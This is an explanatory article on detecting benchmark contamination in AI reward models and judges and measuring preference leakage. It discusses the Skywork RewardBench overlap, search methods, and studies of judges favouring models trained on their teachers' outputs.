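Liu and colleagues chose between checkpoints of Skywork-Reward-V2 using their own human-labelled pairs, which avoids selecting a model on the benchmark used to test it. In the first Skywork project, they compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores. They kept the standard one, so the comparison probably added little to the model's RewardBench score.

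### How much overlap adds to a score

Suppose 20% of the test items overlap with the training data, and the judge is right on 95% of those and 80% of the rest. Its reported score is:

0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 80% = 83%

If 80% is the judge's accuracy on new material, the overlap has added three points. But the overlapping items may also be easier. Questions that turn up in training data are often widely copied, and a judge that had never seen them might still do well on them.

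Retraining can separate the two causes. The developer replaces the overlapping material with the same amount of other data, trains the judge again and compares the scores:

| | Overlapping items | Other items | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 95% | 80% | 83% |
| Retrained judge | 92% | 80% | 82.4% |

In this example, even a judge that did not train on the overlapping items scores 12 points higher on them than on the other items. Training on them therefore accounts for only three points of the 15-point gap and adds 0.6 points to the reported score.

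Removing data can also make a judge worse in general, so the developer should subtract any loss on the other items:

effect of overlap = loss on overlapping items − loss on other items

If the retrained judge had scored 78% on the other items, the effect would be 3 − 2 = 1 point. Differences this small can easily arise by chance, so the developer should train each version more than once.

Deliberate contamination can have a much larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports training Qwen2.5-7B to solve maths and science problems. A version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks, while one trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks averaged 53.3%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%, so a contaminated model will not necessarily rank first. The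 experiment concerned solving problems rather than judging pairs, and accidental overlap would rarely include every test item three times.

### Searching the training data

The simplest search looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both a training prompt and a test prompt. "A shop sells pens at three for $2. How much do twelve pens cost?" has 14 words and therefore seven runs of eight words. If a training prompt differs only in having "four" instead of "three", six of those runs no longer match, but the last one, starting at "for $2", still does. The search would miss the paraphrase about a dozen pens and the same question in French.

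Small formatting changes can also defeat it. Zhilin Wang, first author of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gives two examples in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025): shuffling a multiple-choice question's options, and writing "a." instead of "A)".

N-gram searches can also flag unrelated prompts, because these often share stock phrases. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which removes a training prompt only if it is an exact copy of a test prompt or shares with one both a run of words and something specific, such as a title, a name or a source document. The rule removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. The data may have been nearly clean, or the rule may have missed rewritten prompts.

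Embedding similarity is better at finding paraphrases. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the developer compares the two lists:

similarity = (b · d) / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

Here b is the embedding of the test prompt and d is the embedding of the training prompt. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. *RouteLLM* (2024), a paper on choosing which language model should answer a query, used a similarity threshold of 0.95. It removed the matching items from the test instead of the training data, which avoids retraining but leaves a smaller test.

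A high similarity threshold misses loose paraphrases, while a low one flags harmless questions on the same subject, such as another price problem that needs a different method.

A language model can make finer distinctions, but having it compare every training prompt with every test prompt would cost too much. For example, 80,000 training prompts and 3,000 test prompts make 240 million pairs. Developers therefore use cheaper searches to find candidates. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA selected candidates by word overlap and embeddings, then had Claude Opus 4.6 label each one as direct copy, paraphrase, answer leakage, method leakage, style overlap or no contamination. Claude also rated the unfair advantage from 0 to 4, and NVIDIA removed training items that had one of the first four labels and a rating of at least 3. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical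 Report* (2025) describes a similar combination of exact matching, eight-word runs, embeddings and a language model.

To measure the errors of each method, NVIDIA altered test questions in 13 ways, including paraphrase, translation and cropping, and mixed in unrelated questions from similar benchmarks. The results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of AI agents, were:

| Method used alone | Altered questions found | Unrelated questions flagged |
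|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 26.3% | 0 of 731 |
| Embedding similarity | 61.2% | 0 of 731 |
| Language model | 87.5% | 0 of 731 |

On a second test, GPQA Diamond, the language model wrongly flagged one of 12,032 unrelated questions. The three methods together found 97.2% of paraphrases of Terminal-Bench questions and 93.2% of paraphrases of GPQA questions. For translations, the rates were 94.7% and 79.4%. The rates were lowest for questions with many words removed, at 67.1% and 55.3%, although some of those no longer contained enough information to identify the original question.

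In the real training data, NVIDIA found Chinese translations of maths problems from a public test. Some had a new answer derived from the original one, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. A word search would almost certainly have missed them.

NVIDIA's method has two weaknesses that matter for judges. An item never reaches the language model if the searches that use less compute miss it. The method also searches only for the question, so it doesn't show whether the training data contains the test's responses and label or just its prompt. A developer checking a pairwise judge should search for the responses too.

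### The Skywork case

In September 2024, Skywork AI's *Introduction to Skywork Critic Series Models* presented two pairwise judges built on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The company trained them on public preference data, a few hundred of its own human labels, synthetic pairs and ordinary chat data. It referred readers to its 80,000-pair dataset, now called v0.1, for details of the public data. Skywork AI also said it had verified that the training data contained no RewardBench test material, but it did not describe the check.

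The larger critic scored 93.3 on RewardBench and the smaller one 89.0. Each scored higher than the other text-generating models in its class, but the smaller one beat SFR-Judge-8B by only 0.3 points, so even slight inflation of its score could have changed the order.

Nathan Lambert, the first author of RewardBench, then found that the 80,000 pairs shared prompts with the benchmark. He published the findings and the search script in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*. The script flagged all 5,402 training prompts that shared at least seven consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt. These matched 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts.

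Of the 673 matches, 233 were maths problems and 297 were programming tasks in six languages. Each language had between 44 and 53 matches, so the 297 were probably about 50 tasks repeated in several languages.

Most of the flagged prompts came from Magpie Ultra, the part of the dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The Magpie method gives a chat model an empty conversation and lets it write the user's message. Lambert suspected that Meta had trained the Llama model on some of the RewardBench prompts and that the model then reproduced them. RewardBench had reused some prompts from Alpaca, a popular training set. A developer can therefore add test prompts to a dataset without using the test set directly.

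Liu and colleagues removed the flagged Magpie Ultra pairs to create v0.2. They also searched Preference 700K, the larger collection from their earlier comparison, and Nectar, another widely used preference dataset:

| Dataset | Flagged training prompts | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K v0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K v0.2 | 445 | 460 |

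The cleaning cut the number of flagged training prompts by 92%, but it cut the number of RewardBench prompts with a match in the training data by only 32%. Liu and colleagues thought the remaining matches were probably harmless.

They then retrained their two reward models on v0.2. The RewardBench scores were:

| Category | 8B, v0.1 | 8B, v0.2 | 27B, v0.1 | 27B, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
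| Hard chat | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Both reasoning scores rose after the overlap was removed. If the overlap had helped the models, removing it should have lowered their scores, especially in reasoning, which accounts for 530 of the 673 matched prompts. The leftover matches do not explain the increase, because removing every matching pair gave almost identical results.

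Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences. This is plausible because the overlap was in the prompts, while Magpie Ultra had its own responses and the ArmoRM reward model had picked the winners. A model could therefore have learned preferences that are wrong under RewardBench's labels. However, they saw no obvious difference between the flagged prompts and the others, and did not examine the response pairs in detail.

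The gains may also be due to chance. The averages rose by 0.6 and 0.5 points, less than the margin of error of about 0.9 points for a score of 93% on 2,985 pairs. Chat and hard chat scores moved in opposite directions for the two models. The training procedure may also have changed slightly, because Liu and colleagues mention using a validation set to decide when to stop training only when they describe the retrained models.

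A third possibility is that the base models' training data already included the prompts. If Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama model on them, it may have trained the 8-billion-parameter one on them too. Cleaning the preference data would not undo that earlier training.

The overlapping pairs probably did little to inflate the reward models' scores. Preference 700K matched more RewardBench prompts than v0.1 did, yet the models trained on it scored more than five points lower than those trained on v0.1. Comparing accuracy on the 673 matched prompts with accuracy on the other 2,312 would be a more direct check, but Liu and colleagues give only category averages.

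This evidence doesn't show whether the overlap raised the critics' scores, because the critics produced text, used additional training data and were not part of the retraining experiment. Skywork AI's assurance about the critics' training data is also hard to reconcile with the flagged prompts, whether or not those prompts raised the scores.

Liu and colleagues worried that their later models might have overfitted, and held them back for further testing. The refined selection of 66,000 pairs had brought the larger reward model to 96.3. Adding 20,000 previously discarded pairs raised the larger model to 96.8 and the smaller one to 95.5. A text search could not have ruled overfitting in or out, because repeated selection can fit a dataset to a test even when the two share no wording.

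Lambert added a warning to the RewardBench leaderboard for models known to have trained on the dataset. The problem could easily spread, because developers build on one another's work. In 2025 Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

### Judges with private training data

Skywork did not release the preference data for Skywork-Reward-V2, so outsiders could not search it for test items. Zhilin Wang tried an indirect check. JudgeBench's knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, with an added instruction to repeat the letter of the final answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters. The responses still contained their answers, so a judge that relied on the content should have scored about the same:

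| Skywork reward model | Original | Letters removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 8B, experimental version | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024 model, Llama 8B, trained on v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024 model, Llama 8B, trained on v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The experimental version, which also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, lost about 21 of the 154 pairs. It fell below the standard Llama version, so its lead had depended on the repeated letters. The standard version lost no more than the 2024 models did.

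Wang considers contamination possible but not proved. The experimental model could have learned the format from other questions with the same instruction, and 154 pairs is a small sample. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on that model's JudgeBench score.

Rewording the questions is a more general version of this check. In *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025), accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82% to 64% on paraphrased questions, which the paper treats as strong evidence of contamination. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models from preferences, warns that unstable scores on altered questions do not confirm contamination, which is difficult to prove. A reworded question may, for instance, be harder or less clear.

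The best models of late 2026 show similar drops. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that altering benchmark tasks lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score by 13.3 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 15.8. The evidence of overlap is stronger for some base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. When prompted with a few test examples, they wrote out others from the same test, including the options and answers, which could hardly be a coincidence.

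A small judge inherits whatever its base model has memorised, so contamination in models that are not judges still matters. JudgeBench is particularly exposed because it takes questions from older public tests. NVIDIA found matches for 1,254 MMLU-Pro questions in the data it was preparing for Nemotron 3.5. It removed the items it judged to be contaminated, but other developers may not have searched as thoroughly.

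Outsiders may have only indirect evidence of whether a closed model's training data overlaps with a test set. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), a study of a model that makes decisions and scores text, says it cannot rule out contamination because the training data is not public.

### Newer tests and unused splits

One precaution is to use tests newer than the judge's base model. The base models for RM-NLHF came out in January 2025, so Wang and colleagues used only tests released in December 2024 or later, which excluded RewardBench, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three others. They were especially concerned about the Qwen2.5 models, which sometimes improve even when their training rewards are meaningless. This suggests that the models already knew the material, and a judge's gains from reinforcement learning could have the same cause.

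A date rule does not protect against test items in the judge's own fine-tuning data, or against a new test that reuses old questions. Malik and colleagues used new human-written prompts in RewardBench 2 partly to avoid such reuse. If a test for reward models takes its prompts from a test for chatbots, scores on the two may correlate because of the shared prompts.

Another precaution is to take test items from data that developers normally leave out of training. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses the validation sets of HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF for this reason. Huo, Wang and colleagues also tried to exclude reward models trained on similar data, but this is hard to do consistently. For example, their results include Skywork's 2024 model trained on the v0.2 dataset, which contains pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with the same five kinds of rating as HelpSteer.

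### What a trustworthy report discloses

Readers can only weigh a judge's score if they know how the developer produced it. A trustworthy report gives:

1. The source of every group of prompts, responses, labels and explanations, including the models that wrote them and the exact version of each dataset. Skywork's v0.1 and v0.2 have almost the same name but differ by about 5,000 pairs.
2. The method and threshold of the search for overlap, the text it covered, and the number of matches in both the training data and the test.
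3. The score with and without the matching test items. If they make up a large share of the test, the developer should also retrain the judge without the overlap.
4. Any test that shares a benchmark, a labelling model or a base model with the training data. A shared source can also bias a judge towards related chatbots.
5. The data used to choose the training mixture, settings and checkpoint, and the number of versions that the developer ran on each public test.
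6. A score on at least one test that played no part in those choices, preferably with questions written after the base model's release.

A contamination warning applies only to models whose training data is known, so it can put developers who disclose their data at a disadvantage and give others a reason to keep theirs secret. Zhilin Wang therefore proposes that leaderboards label every model as open-source, open-weight or closed, and that some tests use private data.

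A company choosing a judge for its own product can make a private test from pairs of responses to its users' questions. If it uses these pairs to choose between several judges, it should measure the chosen judge's accuracy on a second set.

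## Judges that share a source with the models they judge

A judge can favour some chatbots unfairly even when its training data contains no test items. Suppose one developer has GPT-4o label the pairs that train a small judge, and another has GPT-4o write the answers that train a chatbot. The chatbot learns to write like GPT-4o, and the judge learns GPT-4o's preferences, which may include a liking for that style. This can change the verdict when the judge compares the chatbot with an unrelated one.

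In the pen example, both chatbots might correctly answer $8. If the chatbot related to the judge restates the question and numbers its steps, as its teacher would, the judge may choose its response because of those features. Searching for copied test prompts would not reveal this preference.

Li, Sun and colleagues named this effect in *Preference Leakage* (2025, revised 2026). It differs from self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers, because the judge wrote neither response. The judges seem unable to detect the connection. When Li and colleagues asked three large models to identify responses from models trained on their data, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. A small classifier could tell three such models apart 82.4% of the time, so the responses did carry recognisable traces. By contrast, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large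 Language Models* (2026) reports that judges favoured their own outputs more when they recognised them.

### Measuring preference leakage

Li and colleagues describe three ways in which a judge can be related to the model that wrote a chatbot's training data:

- **Same model:** one model does both jobs.
- **Inheritance:** one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, or trained on its outputs.
- **Same family:** the two are different versions or sizes, such as two GPT models.

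The main experiment tested the first relation:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback.
2. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, which gave three "students" per base model. They started from versions without instruction training, in case that training had included other models' outputs.
3. The students answered 500 difficult questions from Arena-Hard and 805 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0.
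4. For each pair of students, the two models that had taught them judged the answers.

The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge than it does on average across the two judges. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave it only 36.8%. Gemini's student therefore won 44.9% and 63.2%. The calculation is:

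GPT-4o's student: average 45.95%, gain (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 = 19.9%

Gemini's student: average 54.05%, gain (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 = 16.9%

score = (19.9% + 16.9%) / 2 = 18.4%

When the students are about equally strong and there are no ties, the score is close to the plain gap between the judges, here 18.3 points. If both judges gave the same win rates, the score would be 0. The results were:

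| Student model | Teachers, also acting as judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
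| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

Repeated runs gave similar scores, but rewording the judges' instructions raised the first Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

### Why GPT-4o and Llama showed almost none

The scores for GPT-4o and Llama were not statistically distinguishable from zero, and Li and colleagues do not establish why. They suggest that a model with a more distinctive style gives its students more to copy. Three people also chose between the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favoured its own students most relative to these human choices, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

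The scores fit that order. If each score were the sum of two judges' leanings, the Mistral results would imply about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama. Most of the leakage in the table could then come from Gemini. But simple sums do not fit later results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the effect must also depend on which two models are involved.

A score near zero can also hide a bias that both judges share. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrated GPT-4o's style equally, they would give the same win rates and the score would be 0.

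### What changes the size of the effect

Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The average scores for the three relations were:

| Relation between judge and data source | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

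For the inheritance test, the existing students generated training data for a second generation of Mistral models. GPT-4o and Gemini favoured these second-generation students almost as much as the first. But the data source in this test descended from the judge. Li and colleagues did not test the case of a small distilled judge, which descends from the data source.

In the family tests, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the original judges for the "same series" result, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro replaced them for the other result. The older models may also have been less consistent judges, which would pull the score towards zero.

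Smaller students generally received more undue favour. The score was 26.8% for a Llama 3 student with 1 billion parameters and 23.4% for one with 8 billion. Among Qwen2.5 students, the score peaked at 35.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and was 27.9% for the 14-billion one. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly learn features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting.

The score also rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data. Li and colleagues tried shares of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, with the rest written by people or other models, and found no threshold below which the effect disappeared. The effect was much weaker, at 5.2%, when the teacher only chose between the student's own attempts for DPO. It was weakest in maths and stronger in programming and writing.

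### Attempts to reduce it

Style seems to account for much of the effect. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' responses to remove distinctive features while keeping the meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which replaced the discontinued Gemini 1.5, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when rewriting removed the original style and to 9.8% when it removed the formatting.

They then tested remedies on human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. Their measure, Error Bias, compares two kinds of mistake:

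Error Bias = share of the other model's wins given to the related model − share of the related model's wins given to the other model

| Remedy | Error Bias (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Correction based on similar comparisons | 7.3 |

The last method estimates the bias from held-out comparisons that resemble the current one, so it needs extra data. Paraphrasing did not help here, although rewriting had roughly halved the score in the other experiment. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

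### Evidence from small trained judges

The judges in these experiments were large prompted models. Applying the results to a small distilled judge is partly an inference, because it assumes that the judge learns the teacher's preferences from its training data.

Labels alone can pass a teacher model's preferences to its student. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), teachers that leaned towards different demographic groups' opinions labelled ordinary tasks. Students with 1 to 3 billion parameters trained on those labels, and in every combination tested, the student's opinions shifted in the same direction as its teacher's.

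A more direct test comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Mistral-7B to judge the same pairs using labels and explanations from different teachers. They then tested it on OffsetBias pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer:

| Source of the judge's training judgments | Accuracy when GPT-4's answer is worse | Accuracy on MT-Bench |
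|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.2% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4, corrected with help from GPT-3.5 | 39.1% | 71.5% |

Training on GPT-4's judgments improved the judge on MT-Bench but made it much more likely to accept GPT-4's bad answers. When Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose the same winner, the gap between the two judges shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0. The remaining gap suggests that some of the bias comes from the explanations as well as the labels.

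The correction in the last row removed pairs with doubtful labels and used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the explanations to focus on serious flaws. The judge still scored well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Many of GPT-4's bad answers were polished, so the test cannot fully separate a preference for GPT-4 from an overlapping preference for polish. Park and colleagues note that GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred responses in common judge training sets, which probably trained judges to favor its traits, including length. Liu and colleagues also tested the teacher's own answers, so neither study tested a small judge on answers from another student of its teacher.

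The base model can also bias a judge. Malik and colleagues found that trained reward models ranked answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, even after the researchers accounted for the source of the training data.

A recent test with newer models found no consistent leakage. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to coach dental hygiene students, using 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's text, its scores should have risen relative to those of GPT-6.1 Sol as the training set grew. On correctness, the gap between the two judges grew from 0.059 to 0.168 for the Qwen model but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite model. No measure showed the gap growing for both models. The test could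 have missed an effect that had already levelled off by 1,000 examples, and no experts graded the answers.

### Favouritism or better answers?

A judge may prefer a related model because its answers are better. Zhu and colleagues make this argument for JudgeLM, which learned from GPT-4. JudgeLM chose GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's in 59.0% of comparisons and rated 24.8% as ties. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 500 of GPT-4's wins and found its answer better in 482. But they did not report a similar review of GPT-3.5's wins or the ties, and they did not use an unrelated judge. Their review shows that most of GPT-4's wins were deserved, but it does not show that JudgeLM treated both models equally.

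Having unrelated judges score the same answers helps show whether a judge favours its own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Who Judges Matters* with Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models, none of which judged its own answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. The Yi judge therefore favoured its family by 7.6 points, although 49.7% looks unbiased on its own. Across the four families, this favouritism ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it persisted when the analysis included human labels. Much of it was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge.

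Other studies find less of this bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) detected no family effect after subtracting human ratings and the average leaning of outside judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four self-preference studies but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's. Judges still made many of the same mistakes, and on average 89.6% of the apparent self-preference came from uncertainty about the answer.

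Small judges may be especially prone to both problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared judges' choices with the majority verdict of three unrelated models. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters picked its own answers 41.7 points too often, and the 14-billion-parameter version did so 2.1 points too often. Some of that gap may reflect poor judging rather than favouritism, and the majority verdict matched people's choices on only 74 of 100 pairs.

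Li and colleagues' score also holds the answers fixed, so a difference in quality between the students cannot produce the score on its own. But the score can't show which judge is right. For instance, GPT-4o might value detail that users also want. The Error Bias test uses human labels, so it is stronger evidence of undue favour.

### Checking a judge for shared sources

Before comparing chatbots, a developer should list the judge's base model and the models that supplied its labels and explanations, then list each chatbot's base model and the models that supplied its training data. If a model or family appears on both sides, a second judge from an unrelated source should assess the same saved responses in both orders. If the first judge gives the related chatbot 60% of wins and the second gives it 52%, the eight-point gap may mean the first judge favors that chatbot. Running both judges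 on unrelated chatbots shows whether they normally differ by that much.

Human labels can show whether the gap is unfair. People should label a random sample of pairs without knowing which chatbot wrote each response, and the developer can then calculate Error Bias. Suppose people prefer the related chatbot's response in 100 pairs and the judge disagrees in 12 of them, while people prefer the other chatbot's response in another 100 and the judge disagrees in 30. The Error Bias is 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, so a few dozen labels would not be enough.

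Hiding the chatbots' names from the judge is no substitute for using a judge with a different source. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing the names slightly reduced self-preference. Averaging several judges helps only if they have different sources, since three small judges distilled from GPT-4o could all repeat its preferences. A developer who can retrain the judge is safest using human labels or a teacher model that supplied no data to the chatbots under test.
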